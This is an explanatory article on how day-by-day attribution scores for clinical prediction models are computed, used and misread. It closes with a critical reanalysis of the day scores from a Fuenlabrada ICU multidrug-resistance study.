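# Which days of a hospital stay drive a clinical model's prediction: scoring them, using the scores and misreading them

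## What a day score measures

Time-slot relevance analysis is a family of methods for explaining the predictions a computer model makes from a patient's hospital record. The model processes the record day by day and outputs the probability of an outcome such as death, sepsis (organ failure that follows an infection) or infection with a germ that resists several antibiotics. The analysis assigns each day of the stay a day score, which measures how much the information recorded that day contributed to the model's prediction or to its accuracy. The scores often appear on screen as a timeline with the high-scoring days in a stronger colour, and some researchers have proposed using them to show clinicians when to be most vigilant.

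### The record and the model

Electronic health records hold demographics, laboratory tests, vital signs, questionnaire results and other clinical information (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022, *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*). For a sequential model, researchers arrange each patient's data in a table with a row for each variable and a column for each time slot. A time slot usually covers 24 hours, but sometimes an hour or a few minutes.

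Martínez-Agüero, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance*, built such tables for an intensive care unit in Fuenlabrada, near Madrid. Each table has one column for each day of the patient's stay. One row holds a 1 for each day the patient was on a ventilator and a 0 for every other day. Another gives the number of patients in the unit each day who carried a resistant germ. Eight facts that do not change during the stay, including age, gender, the reason for admission and a severity score called SAPS-3, are kept outside the table. Any part of a prediction that rests on those facts cannot be attributed to a particular day.

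Most cells of a typical table are empty. In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016) examined 99 variables from 19,714 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, and found that on average 96 per cent of a variable's values were missing. In a second public collection, with 33 variables, the figure was 82 per cent. In their example of how to record the gaps, a variable with the readings 47, 49, gap, 40, gap, 43, 55 gets a second row of 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, which marks the real measurements, and a third row with the time since the last one. The gaps are worth recording because how often staff measured a variable correlated with whether the patient died.

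Many models also need a number in every cell. In *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017) filled each gap with the patient's previous value, or with a preset normal value if there was none, and added a flag for whether the number had been measured. So the column for day 4 may contain a blood test result from day 2 and a flag showing that nobody repeated the test. A score for day 4 applies to the contents of that column, which are not quite the same as what happened to the patient that day.

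A recurrent neural network processes the columns in order. It keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the stay so far, and computes each day's state from the previous day's state and the new column. A common version is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced for translating text. It has two gates, each a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh every day. The reset gate controls how much of yesterday's state goes into a candidate for today's state, together with today's column. The update gate, $z_t$, then mixes the old state with the candidate, entry by entry:

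$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\,\tilde{h}_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the state on day $t$ and $\tilde{h}_t$ is the candidate. Some papers swap $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$. If the update gate for an entry stays at 0.9, then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of its day-1 value carries over directly to day 5. At 0.5, only about 6 per cent does. A final layer turns the last state into a probability, so day 1 can affect a prediction on day 5 only through the states in between. In one of their networks, Martínez-Agüero and colleagues used the fixed facts to compute the hidden state that precedes day 1.

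The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, connects day 5 to day 1 in a single step, without such a chain. For every day it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one day's query with the keys of all the days, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and represents that day as the weighted sum of the values. This procedure ignores the order of the days, so the designers add a code for each position to the input. They can also mask later positions by giving them a weight of zero. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, used such a mask in a model of circulatory failure so that no prediction could use data from a later time.

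A model's prediction time is the moment at which it makes a prediction, and models differ in how many they have. Harutyunyan and colleagues set up two tasks on the same database. In one, a model uses the first 48 hours of an ICU stay to predict once whether the patient will die before leaving hospital. That task has 21,139 stays, of which 13 per cent ended in death. In the other, a model predicts every hour, starting four hours after admission, whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. This gives about 3.4 million predictions, and death followed within that time in 2 per cent of them. Both outputs could be labelled "risk of death" on a screen, although the first covers the rest of the hospital stay and the second covers only the next 24 hours.

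The Fuenlabrada unit also has models of both kinds. The networks of Martínez-Agüero and colleagues produce a value for every time slot, and the researchers keep only the last as the prediction for the stay. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition*, Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) trained a GRU to give a probability of resistance for each day. A five-day stay has five day scores if the model makes a single prediction, but fifteen if it makes one every day, because the prediction on day 1 has one score, the prediction on day 2 has two, and so on. With daily predictions, a timeline of five coloured boxes therefore shows only one of the five sets of scores, or some blend of them.

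### Scores for one patient and for many

An attribution is any method that divides a model's output among its inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it for a model $F$ whose output lies between 0 and 1. Besides the input $x$ they require a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of information. The attribution is a list of contributions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, one for each input. Their own method has a further property, which they call completeness:

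$$a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n = F(x) - F(x')$$

In a hospital table, each input is a cell holding one variable on one day, and a day score is the sum of the cell scores in that day's column. If the model outputs 8 per cent for the baseline and 33 per cent for the patient, the days and the fixed facts share the difference of 25 percentage points. A different baseline would change that total. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, object that scores for single cells lack coherence over time and structure across variables. Summing a column makes the result easier to read but does not make the cell scores steadier.

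The sign of such a score shows whether the data raised (positive) or lowered (negative) the prediction relative to the baseline. In a worked case in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the contributions sum to −0.19, which puts that patient's predicted risk about 36 per cent below the average patient's. In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025), the words "poor prognosis" in a clinical note raise the predicted risk of death, while "transfer to step-down", a move to a less intensive ward, lowers it.

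An absolute score adds up the sizes of a day's contributions and ignores their signs. Suppose that on one day a falling blood pressure adds 8 points to the predicted risk and improving kidney tests subtract 7. The signed score for the day is +1, but the absolute score is 15, so the day is strongly coloured on the timeline. A day on which the patient only improved can be strongly coloured too, so a reader needs to know which kind of score the colours show.

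Even a signed score is easy to misread. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test against the doctor's request. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise blood glucose. If the reading is high, a large breakfast makes diabetes less probable because the breakfast already accounts for the reading. The carbohydrates therefore receive a negative score, even though eating them does not protect against diabetes.

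These are all patient scores, meaning that each concerns one patient's prediction. A cohort score covers many patients at once. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) brought 26 explanation methods into one framework and showed that they differ, among other things, in what they measure when they withhold part of the input. Some measure whether one patient's prediction goes up or down, and others measure how much worse the predictions become across the whole dataset. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues computed a cohort score of the second kind by altering one day's data for all patients and measuring the loss of performance. This score requires known outcomes. It also doesn't show whether a day's data raised or lowered the predictions, because a day scores highly if its data make them more correct, whether by raising them for patients who fall ill or by lowering them for patients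 who do not.

Averaging patient scores also gives a cohort score, but the result depends heavily on whether the scores keep their signs. If day 2 adds 10 points for half the patients and subtracts 10 for the other half, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is 10. A cohort score also doesn't carry over to individual patients. Day 2 might rank first because one patient in five has a decisive test result then, and it may matter very little for the other four.

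### Four questions about one timeline

In a hypothetical example, at the end of each day a model predicts the probability that a patient in intensive care will acquire a resistant infection before discharge.

| Day | Predicted risk | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | +2 (from a baseline of 8%) | Staff insert a catheter, and germs enter with it |
| 2 | 12% | +2 | Nothing remarkable |
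| 3 | 30% | +18 | Fever, rising white cell count |
| 4 | 32% | +2 | Fever continues |
| 5 | 33% | +1 | Fever continues |
| 6 | none | none | The laboratory confirms a resistant germ |

Of the four questions, a day score addresses only which day's data moved the prediction. Here it was probably day 3's. The simplest method credits each day with the change that followed its data, which gives 18 of the 25 points to day 3. Other methods may split the 25 points differently. If the fever raises the output so much only in combination with something recorded on day 1, a method that shares the credit for combinations will assign part of the 18 points to day 1.

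Predicted risk was highest on day 5, at 33 per cent, although day 5's own data added only one percentage point. Predicted risk stays high after the day whose data raised it.

The day on which the event is most likely depends instead on the hazard, the probability that the event happens on a given day among patients still at risk that day. To estimate the hazard for day 6, one would take similar patients who reached day 6 without the infection and calculate the proportion who acquired it that day. The daily hazards cannot be worked out from the model's 33 per cent, which is equally consistent with a sharp peak on day 6 and a steady 2 per cent a day for twenty days, since 1 − 0.98²⁰ is about 33 per cent.

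In real predictions, too, high risk is only loosely tied to the date of the event. Harutyunyan and colleagues took their best model, which was trained to predict death within 24 hours, and plotted its hourly predictions over the last 100 hours of 100 patients who died in the ICU. In many cases the predicted risk was high days before the death. In many others it rose only in the last few hours, and in a few it was not high even in the final hour.

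In this story, acting would have helped on day 1, when more care with the catheter might have kept the germs out. But day 1 has a score of only 2. If nearly every patient in the unit gets a catheter, its presence in the record hardly distinguishes one patient from another and barely changes the prediction, even though the catheter is just as dangerous. A day score compares the model's output with and without certain data, so it doesn't measure the causal effect of an action on the patient.

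Even with much simpler displays, readers mistake a score for a measure of how the prediction would change if the input changed. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. Age has a score of −0.22 for a patient aged 43 and zero for another aged 53. A reader may infer that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher at a greater age. That inference is sound if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each variable, but not in general. Another common mistake is to read the scores as causal relationships in the world. Similarly, day 3's score of 18 does not show a clinician what the model would have predicted for a slightly milder fever, let alone what treating the fever would have done.

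### Legitimate uses

A day score can still help to audit a model. Suppose the highest scores in a sepsis model keep falling on the day when doctors ordered a blood culture. The model may then be picking up the doctors' suspicion rather than detecting sepsis before they do, and a hospital would want to know that before buying it. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that it is hard to separate a model's errors from those of the attribution method, so an odd score is a reason to check both. *cc-Shapley* goes further and calls it an illusion that attributions can show whether a model is correct without causal knowledge about the variables. That seems right for judging the model, but it seems less of a problem if the aim is only to find days that deserve a closer look.

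Scores can also direct chart review. A doctor with a two-week record to read might open day 3 first if it scored highest. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a similar use for images, where an attribution could point a doctor to the part behind a recommendation. Some high-scoring days will show nothing useful. In *GARLIC* (2026), which presents a model for intensive care data, the researchers could not tell why certain stable time points stood out over others that looked much the same. Opening an unhelpful day first wastes only a few minutes, provided the doctor also reads the rest of the chart.

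Finally, day scores can suggest hypotheses. If day 2 scores highest in several cohorts, a researcher has reason to ask what usually happens in the unit on day 2 and to design a study of it. The scores cannot replace that study, because they capture associations in the model, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that a high value may point to a proxy for something unmeasured. For example, day 2 might matter because staff tend to insert a device then, or because the patients who need the device were already sicker in a way that nobody recorded.

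## Preparing the stay and scoring each day across a cohort

Computing a cohort score on patients outside the training data is quick once the model is trained. The earlier choices take more care because they determine what "day 3" means and how high its score can go.

### Prediction time and alignment

The researcher first chooses the output to be explained and the prediction time. *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the observation window, which supplies the model's inputs, from the prediction window, in which the event must occur to count. A full specification would be "sepsis within 12 hours, predicted at 8 a.m. on day 3 from everything recorded since admission".

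The model's inputs may include only data that staff could have seen by the prediction time, which hospital timestamps can make hard to determine. A positive microbiology result, for example, often arrives more than a day after a nurse takes the blood. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, advise using the result time for the model's inputs and the sample time for dating the outcome. For a drug order with a date but no time, their cautious option is to place it at the end of the day. If a result that arrived on day 4 is entered under day 2, its influence counts toward day 2's score, and a reader will think day 2 held an early warning. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* adds that researchers should divide patients into training and test groups before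 cutting their stays into overlapping windows, because otherwise the same patient can appear in both groups.

The next choice is whether to count days forward from admission (left alignment) or back from the event (right alignment). With left alignment, column 3 holds everyone's third day. Right alignment can produce a score for "two days before onset", but nobody on the ward knows when a patient is two days from onset, and patients without the event have no onset to count from.

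Lauritsen and colleagues compared four set-ups on the same 19,976 Danish admissions using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). When they predicted sepsis exactly 12 hours before its onset, and at a random time for patients without sepsis, the best model reached 0.906. When they predicted every six hours, or whenever staff assessed the patient, the best models reached only 0.75 to 0.78. The first set-up requires knowing in advance whether and when a patient will develop sepsis. Its model also linked high blood oxygen with sepsis, which the researchers call wrong and suspect came from the set-up.

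Left-aligned stays still need an end. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues end a stay on the day the laboratory identifies a resistant culture or, if there is none, on the day the patient leaves the unit, and they keep at most the first 14 days. A patient's last column may therefore hold a detection or a discharge. To measure how much the choice of end affects performance, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, gave each patient without sepsis an artificial end, copied from the onset time of a patient with sepsis. On MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, this lowered the AUROC of predictions made six hours before the end by 0.14. Patients are usually stable just before discharge, so those hours are easy to classify. On data from Berlin, the change made almost no difference. Where these easy hours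 do affect performance, late days can get high scores merely because they show who is about to go home.

### Slot width and short stays

The width of a time slot should suit the schedule of care. *Time Aggregation and Model Interpretation for Deep Multivariate Longitudinal Patient Outcome Forecasting* (Norgeot, Lituiev and colleagues, 2018) predicted whether a patient's rheumatoid arthritis would be under control at the next clinic visit. It used slots of 100 days, the median gap between visits, and kept the latest value of each variable in each slot. The model in *Deep Learning Model to Predict Serious Infection Among Children* takes in new data every 8 hours, to match shift changes and ward rounds.

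Narrower time slots preserve more of the order of events but leave most slots empty. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends summarising meaningful windows by the latest value, the extremes, the average and the trend, rather than putting everything into hourly slots. A day's score can reflect only what the summary keeps, so if it keeps only the latest temperature, a morning fever that has gone by evening doesn't affect the score.

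Hourly scores also don't add up to a daily score. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is low throughout day 3. If the researcher disturbs a single hour, the other 23 still carry the same information, so every hour may score close to zero. Disturbing the whole day could change the model's prediction a lot.

Stays also differ in length. A patient who leaves after four days has no data in columns 5 to 14. A recurrent network can stop at the last real column or use a mask to skip the empty ones, but many other models need every column filled. *Artificial intelligence algorithm to predict the requirement of neonatal endotracheal intubation* describes a model that needs three hours of data. For 31 per cent of patients, the researchers had to fill missing hours with later values, and they warn that this may have biased the analysis. Filling hours this way also gives an early hour part of the score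 that belongs to a later one.

Masking solves that problem, but averaging over the whole cohort still understates how much a day matters when few patients have it. Suppose all 1,000 patients in a cohort have a day 2 but only 100 have a day 11. Disturbing day 11 raises the prediction error of those 100 by 0.20 each, which is 0.02 when averaged over the cohort. Disturbing day 2 raises everyone's error by 0.05. Day 2 gets the higher score, although day 11 matters four times as much for the patients who have one. Each day's score should therefore appear with the number of patients who have that day. A researcher can also compute the score for those patients alone, but patients with long stays differ from the rest and are often sicker.

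### Choosing the performance measure

Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, is usually a poor measure. In the Fuenlabrada data 605 of 3,158 stays had a resistant culture, so a model that always predicts "no" is right 81 per cent of the time. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues warn about this, although they also give accuracy as their example of a measure for scoring days. Accuracy also changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold between "no" and "yes". If the threshold is 50 per cent and disturbing day 3 cuts a patient's predicted risk from 45 to 10 per cent, accuracy does not change.

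Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, studied how a rare outcome affects importance scores in models that combine many decision trees. They simulated data with 15 variables related to the outcome and 50 unrelated ones, and made the rarer outcome steadily rarer. The trees then put nearly every case in the common class, so scrambling a useful variable hardly changed the error rate. With 500 cases, 1 per cent of them positive, scores based on the error rate no longer separated the 15 useful variables from the rest, but scores based on AUROC still did. With 1,000 cases, both kinds of score worked well until the rarer class fell below about 10 per cent.

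AUROC is a better default, and it doesn't depend on how common the outcome is. But it uses only the ranking of the predictions. If disturbing day 3 raised every patient's predicted risk by the same 20 points, the AUROC would stay the same while all the probabilities became wrong. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), would normally change, so it makes sense to report both. The area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight to rare positives, but it changes with how common they are. In the Danish study its best value was 0.466 with one positive per 15 negatives and 0.007 with one per 750. That makes it awkward for comparing days on which different groups of patients remain.

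### Disturbing one day

If $P$ is the chosen measure, the cohort score of day $t$ is

$$S_t = P(\text{intact data}) - P(\text{data with day } t \text{ disturbed})$$

A day's score is the model's performance on intact data minus its performance with that day disturbed. The model stays fixed. If its AUROC is 0.78 on intact data and 0.74 with day 2 disturbed, day 2 scores 0.04. For an error measure such as the Brier score, where lower is better, the score is the error with the day disturbed minus the error on intact data.

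Martínez-Agüero and colleagues computed their published day scores with a version they call Time Perturbation Importance. They add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to every variable on day $t$ for all patients in the validation set and leave the other days unchanged. They preferred noise to permutation, or shuffling, because exchanging one day's data for another's would break the order of the series. This objection is fair for swapping days within a stay but doesn't apply to swapping the same day between patients.

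Norgeot and colleagues scored each variable in each time slot by replacing every test patient's value with a random one from the same variable and slot in the training data. They did this 20 times and averaged the resulting AUROCs. Recent slots mattered more than distant ones. To score a whole day, a researcher would replace all of that day's values, preferably with a full day from a single donor patient so that the substituted blood pressure and drugs belong together.

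Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, worked out what permutation measures in a simple case. Suppose the model adds up separate contributions and the performance measure is squared error. Let $g_t$ be the contribution of the permuted period, $g_{\text{rest}}$ the contribution of everything else and $Y$ the outcome. Applied to a whole day, their result says that the expected score is

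$$2\,[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, g_t) - \operatorname{Cov}(g_t, g_{\text{rest}})]$$

If the model's errors are unrelated to $g_t$, this simplifies to $2\operatorname{Var}(g_t)$, so a day scores highly when its contribution differs a lot between patients. The catheter that nearly every patient receives adds almost nothing to that variance.

A single round of noise or shuffling can give an unusual score by chance, so the researcher repeats it with fresh random draws and averages the scores. Averaging does not account for the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients. To estimate that uncertainty, Do and colleagues resampled their patients 1,000 times, and when they compared two evaluation methods they applied both to the same resample. The researcher can do the same for day scores by drawing patients with replacement, computing the AUROC with and without the disturbance for each draw,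 and reporting the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the differences. The researcher should draw patients rather than stays because one patient can have several stays, as in Fuenlabrada, where 3,158 stays came from 2,784 people. The interval still describes only one trained model, and training it again from other starting values may change how the days rank.

### What to put in the day's place

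The removal rule decides what the score measures, and every common rule can produce records that no hospital would ever hold.

| Removal rule | What the score measures | Example of an impossible record |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Loss from errors of a chosen size in the day's data | An antibiotic coded 0 or 1 becomes 0.3 or −0.2 |
| The same day from another patient | Loss when the day's data belong to someone else | A count of days on the ventilator runs 2, 9, 4 |
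| Population mean | Loss when the day looks average | Every patient is 0.3 on a ventilator |
| Previous day's values | What the day added to the day before | The time since the last blood test stands still overnight |
| Draw from a model of the missing day | What the day adds to the other days | Any of these, if the model is poor |

The amount of noise matters a great deal. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues rescale every variable to a standard deviation of 1 before training. If the noise on that scale has standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation between the disturbed and original values is $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. This is 0.71 for $\sigma = 1$, so much of the original information remains. It drops to 0.32 for $\sigma = 3$, but many values then lie far outside the range of the training data.

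Yes-or-no variables cause a further distortion. An antibiotic given on 5 per cent of patient-days has a standard deviation of about 0.22 before rescaling, so "no" and "yes" are 4.6 standard deviations apart afterwards, and noise with $\sigma = 1$ will rarely blur the two. For a ventilator in use on half of all days, the gap is only 2 standard deviations, and the same noise hides much more of the difference. The day score therefore gives too little weight to rare treatments, for no clinical reason.

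Permutation keeps each value realistic but can create unrealistic combinations of values. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. After the pregnancy column is shuffled, the score depends as much on predictions for pregnant men as for pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model has to extrapolate. In a simulation with ten variables, two of them closely correlated, random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair as more important than three others with the same true effect. A linear model ranked all five correctly.

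Neighbouring days in a hospital record are often very similar, especially if the researchers filled gaps with earlier values. Permuting one of them can therefore overstate its importance. Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing new values that fit the remaining data, or removing the variable and training a new model. With both methods, a correlated pair of variables lost importance because each could partly stand in for the other. Two nearly identical days might therefore both score close to zero even if the model relies heavily on what they share. Disturbing both days together would reveal this reliance. Training a new model also tests whether another model could perform well without the day, rather than what the existing model uses.

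Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a way to draw values that fit a case's other variables. They transform each variable so that its values follow a bell curve, predict it from all the others, shuffle only the prediction errors between cases, add them back and convert the result to the original scale. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula, a bell-curve model of how variables move together, describes the data. It seems doubtful that one would describe a table full of yes-or-no treatments and missing tests. Sood and Craven also say that modeling temporal data accurately enough for this purpose is challenging.

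The mean and the previous day's values need no such model, but the researcher must decide how to set the flags for missing measurements. Do and colleagues flagged their gaps and used the training mean wherever there was no earlier value to carry forward. If a researcher replaces a day with means and sets all its flags to "not measured", the record resembles the data such a model was trained on. But the flags also suggest that nobody thought the patient needed a test that day, which may itself lower the predicted risk. Leaving the flags unchanged tests only the effect of the values. The previous day's values are the natural choice for measuring what was new on day $t$, although day 1 then needs a different rule.

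For most hospital tables, a whole column from a similar patient who was still in the unit on that day seems a sensible first choice of replacement. It keeps yes-or-no variables intact and avoids the worst mismatches. If the days rank differently under a second replacement rule, the ranking reflects the rules as much as the model.

### Finding the window and testing the order

A fixed slot may not match the period a model relies on. Sood and Craven's method, TIME, looks for that period separately for each variable. It first swaps the variable's whole series between patients and measures the increase in error. If the increase is significant, it searches for how much of the beginning and end it can swap without increasing the error much, and treats the remaining middle as the important window. In their hospital analysis, each swapped end had to account for less than 2.5 per cent of the variable's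 total importance. The search avoids testing all 1,128 windows of two or more hours in a 48-hour series.

The method then shuffles the values inside the window within each patient's own record. If the error rises, the order matters, as it would for a model that distinguishes a rising heart rate from a falling one. Each test compares the original error with the errors after many shuffles:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles with an error no higher than the original} + 1}{\text{number of shuffles} + 1}$$

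With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/201, or about 0.005. Because there are many tests, a correction is applied to keep the expected share of false findings below 10 per cent.

In simulations with ten variables, five of them relevant, TIME found 93 per cent of the relevant variables, and about 4 per cent of its findings were false. Ordinary permutation of single time points found 84 per cent, and 16 per cent of its findings were false. However, each simulated variable had one continuous window, which is what TIME searches for.

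Sood and Craven applied TIME to an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates similar to a GRU's, trained for Harutyunyan and colleagues' 48-hour mortality task on MIMIC-III. The model used 76 variables recorded hourly. TIME found 31 of them important, and their windows almost always covered the more recent hours. For some, the order of the values mattered too. The researchers expected the recent hours to dominate, since signs of approaching death tend to appear late. Filling gaps in the data may also have contributed, because the last column already contains the latest known value of every variable.

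As a check, they retrained the network on only those 31 variables, with everything outside the windows set to zero. The AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original. Twenty networks trained on 31 randomly chosen variables and windows averaged 0.801. The selected data were clearly better than random selections, but the random selections did well enough to show that much of the record is redundant. A variable or an hour that TIME leaves out may still hold useful information that the model also gets from elsewhere.

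TIME requires series of equal length, so it cannot be applied directly to stays that vary from one to 14 days. It also assumes that each variable has only one important window. If a blood test matters on admission and again just before the prediction, the method will report one long window that includes the unimportant hours in between.

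## The Fuenlabrada study and what its day scores support

Martínez-Agüero and colleagues studied stays that vary in length in this way. The University Hospital of Fuenlabrada recorded 3,158 intensive care stays between January 2004 and February 2020, and in 605 of them the laboratory found a germ resistant to several kinds of antibiotic. The researchers trained models to predict which stays would have such a germ and then scored the days.

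### The model behind the scores

Each stay is a table with up to 14 daily columns and 56 rows. One row marks ventilation, 23 mark the families of antibiotics the patient received, and seven count earlier cultures that grew germs without multidrug resistance. The remaining 25 give the number of other patients in the unit, how many of them carried a resistant germ and how many took each family of antibiotics. The table doesn't include temperature or blood tests, so a fever on day 3 can't raise that day's score directly, although the antibiotics that doctors prescribe for it can.

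The day scores come from the GRU whose starting state depends on the admission facts. A smaller network turns the eight facts into numbers, weights them differently for each patient and sets the GRU's starting state to the result instead of the usual zeros. Two patients with identical daily records can therefore get different predictions if one was older or sicker on arrival.

This model reached an average ROC AUC of 76.74 (0.767 on the scale used for AUROC so far) over three random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.36 points. The same kind of network without the admission facts reached 75.50, and a network with only the admission facts reached 62.29. Three other ways of combining the two sources each reached about 76.2. Most of the performance therefore comes from the daily data, and the method of combining them with the admission facts makes little difference.

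During training, the researchers weighted a missed positive about four times as heavily as a false alarm. The model correctly classified 79 per cent of the positive stays but only 59 per cent of the others. With 19 per cent of stays positive, about 31 of every 100 stays it classed as positive would have had a resistant culture. The researchers later raised the figure to 84.33 by keeping only three daily variables and three admission facts. They computed the day scores before that step, so the scores describe the weaker model, and the better one may rely on different days.

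### The published scores

Day 3 scored highest, at 1.00, and day 2 came next with 0.91. Day 14 scored 0.41, day 4 scored 0.38, day 11 scored 0.29 and day 1 scored 0.26. The other eight days averaged 0.14.

The researchers probably divided all the scores by the largest, since the top score is exactly 1.00. They do not report the loss of performance that this score represents, so it could be a fall in AUROC of 0.10 or of 0.005. They also give no margins of error. This omission matters most for day 11, because its score stands out from those of the neighbouring days for no obvious reason and relatively few patients stay that long.

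The researchers also made heatmaps that score each variable on each day. Two show attention weights, which the network learns and multiplies by its inputs. A third shows a mask, which marks the cells that the trained model's prediction depends on most. All three gave high scores to ventilation and to the number of other patients with resistant germs. The early days stood out in both attention maps, and in one of them three families of antibiotics (carbapenems, glycopeptides and penicillins) also scored highly on the day of admission. The mask also gave high scores to earlier cultures and to the number of other patients in the unit.

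The heatmaps suggest which variables lie behind the scores, and the attention maps also indicate that early data matter. But the attention maps and the noise test differ on which early day matters most, since day 1 scored only 0.26 in the noise test. This may be partly because the noise isn't applied to the admission facts. If the severity score already gives the model a measure of how sick a patient was on arrival, adding noise to the day-1 column has little effect. A low score for day 1 therefore doesn't show that a patient's condition on arrival is unimportant.

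Just before presenting the scores, the researchers write that an analysis of this kind could allow physicians to be "extremely vigilant" on certain days and so avoid the emergence of resistant germs. They did not test whether this would work, and their conclusions do not name a day for extra vigilance. They are more careful about the results themselves. They call the first days the most relevant for the prediction and say this is expected because many patients develop resistance within 72 hours. They link the score of day 14 to the patients whose records they cut off there. An exploratory analysis convinced them that this score did not mean the model needed longer records.

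### Resistance within 72 hours

If the 72-hour explanation is right, it weakens the case for vigilance on day 3. The laboratory needs at least 48 hours to grow a germ and test it against antibiotics, and the researchers date a positive stay by the day the laboratory identified the resistant germ. If they count the 72 hours the same way, the samples behind those results were taken in roughly the first 24 hours of the stay, so many of these patients probably already had the germ when they were admitted.

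Mora-Jiménez, Tarancón-Rey and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial Intelligence to Get Insights of Multi-Drug Resistance Risk Factors* that, by convention, clinicians do not count resistance as acquired in intensive care if a culture from the first 48 hours is positive. Their study of the same unit found 270 such cases among 3,013 stays from 2004 to 2016. If the two studies counted cases the same way, those 270 would make up 45 per cent of the 605 positive stays, even though the 605 cover three more years. Vigilance on day 3 can't prevent a patient from acquiring a germ that was already there on day 1. It might keep the germ from spreading to other patients, but the model does not predict that.

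The screening timetable may also shape the scores. *Early Detection of Multidrug Resistance Using Multivariate Time Series Analysis* (Escudero-Arnanz, Marques and colleagues, 2025) describes the timetable for this unit. Until June 2013, staff took admission swabs only from high-risk patients, and after that from everyone. Throughout the period, they also took cultures from all patients every Tuesday. A patient who arrives on a Monday has the first weekly culture on day 2, and one who arrives on a Wednesday has it on day 7, so the weekly cultures spread findings over the first week or so. Admission swabs concentrate findings instead. If staff take a swab on day 1 and the result arrives 48 hours later, the record ends on day 3, the day with the highest score.

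The 2013 change may also explain why Martínez-Agüero and colleagues selected the year of admission for all five of their models when they ranked the variables by permutation. Wider screening may have found more resistant germs in the later years.

If a positive record runs until the laboratory's result, its last columns cover days when staff were already waiting for that result. Suppose a doctor takes a sample from an infected wound on day 1 and starts a carbapenem on day 2, and the laboratory reports a resistant germ on day 3. The carbapenem helps the model predict resistance, but only because the doctor already suspected a serious infection.

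In the 2025 study, the researchers dated the records differently. The last column of a positive record is the day of the positive culture, 24 to 48 hours before the identification. Switching conventions would move the end of every positive record by a day or two, and a peak on day 3 could move with it even if the patients and their care were the same.

### Where the records end

A simpler explanation than the 72-hour one, which depends on when resistance appears, would be that many records end on day 3. Unless a record is cut off at day 14, its last column is the day of the resistant result or of discharge. That column reaches the final hidden state more directly than any earlier one, so damaging it may harm the prediction most, whatever its date.

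An invented cohort shows how far this could go. Suppose that disturbing a day causes a wrong prediction for an extra 20 per cent of the patients whose record ends that day, and for an extra 2 per cent of the others who are present. If $n_t$ records end on day $t$ and $N_t$ patients have a day $t$, the number of added errors is

$$E_t = 0.20\,n_t + 0.02\,(N_t - n_t)$$

Of 1,000 stays, 50 end on day 1, 250 on day 2, 300 on day 3, 120 on day 4, and 20 on each of days 5 to 13. The last 100 reach day 14, where the records stop. On day 3, 700 patients are present. Disturbing that day adds 60 errors among the 300 whose records end that day and 8 among the other 400, for a total of 68.

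| Day | Records ending | Patients present | Added errors | Divided by the largest | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 29 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 250 | 950 | 64 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 300 | 700 | 68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 120 | 400 | 29.6 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 5 to 13 | 20 a day | 280 falling to 120 | 9.2 falling to 6 | about 0.1 | 0.29 on day 11, otherwise 0.14 on average |
| 14 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

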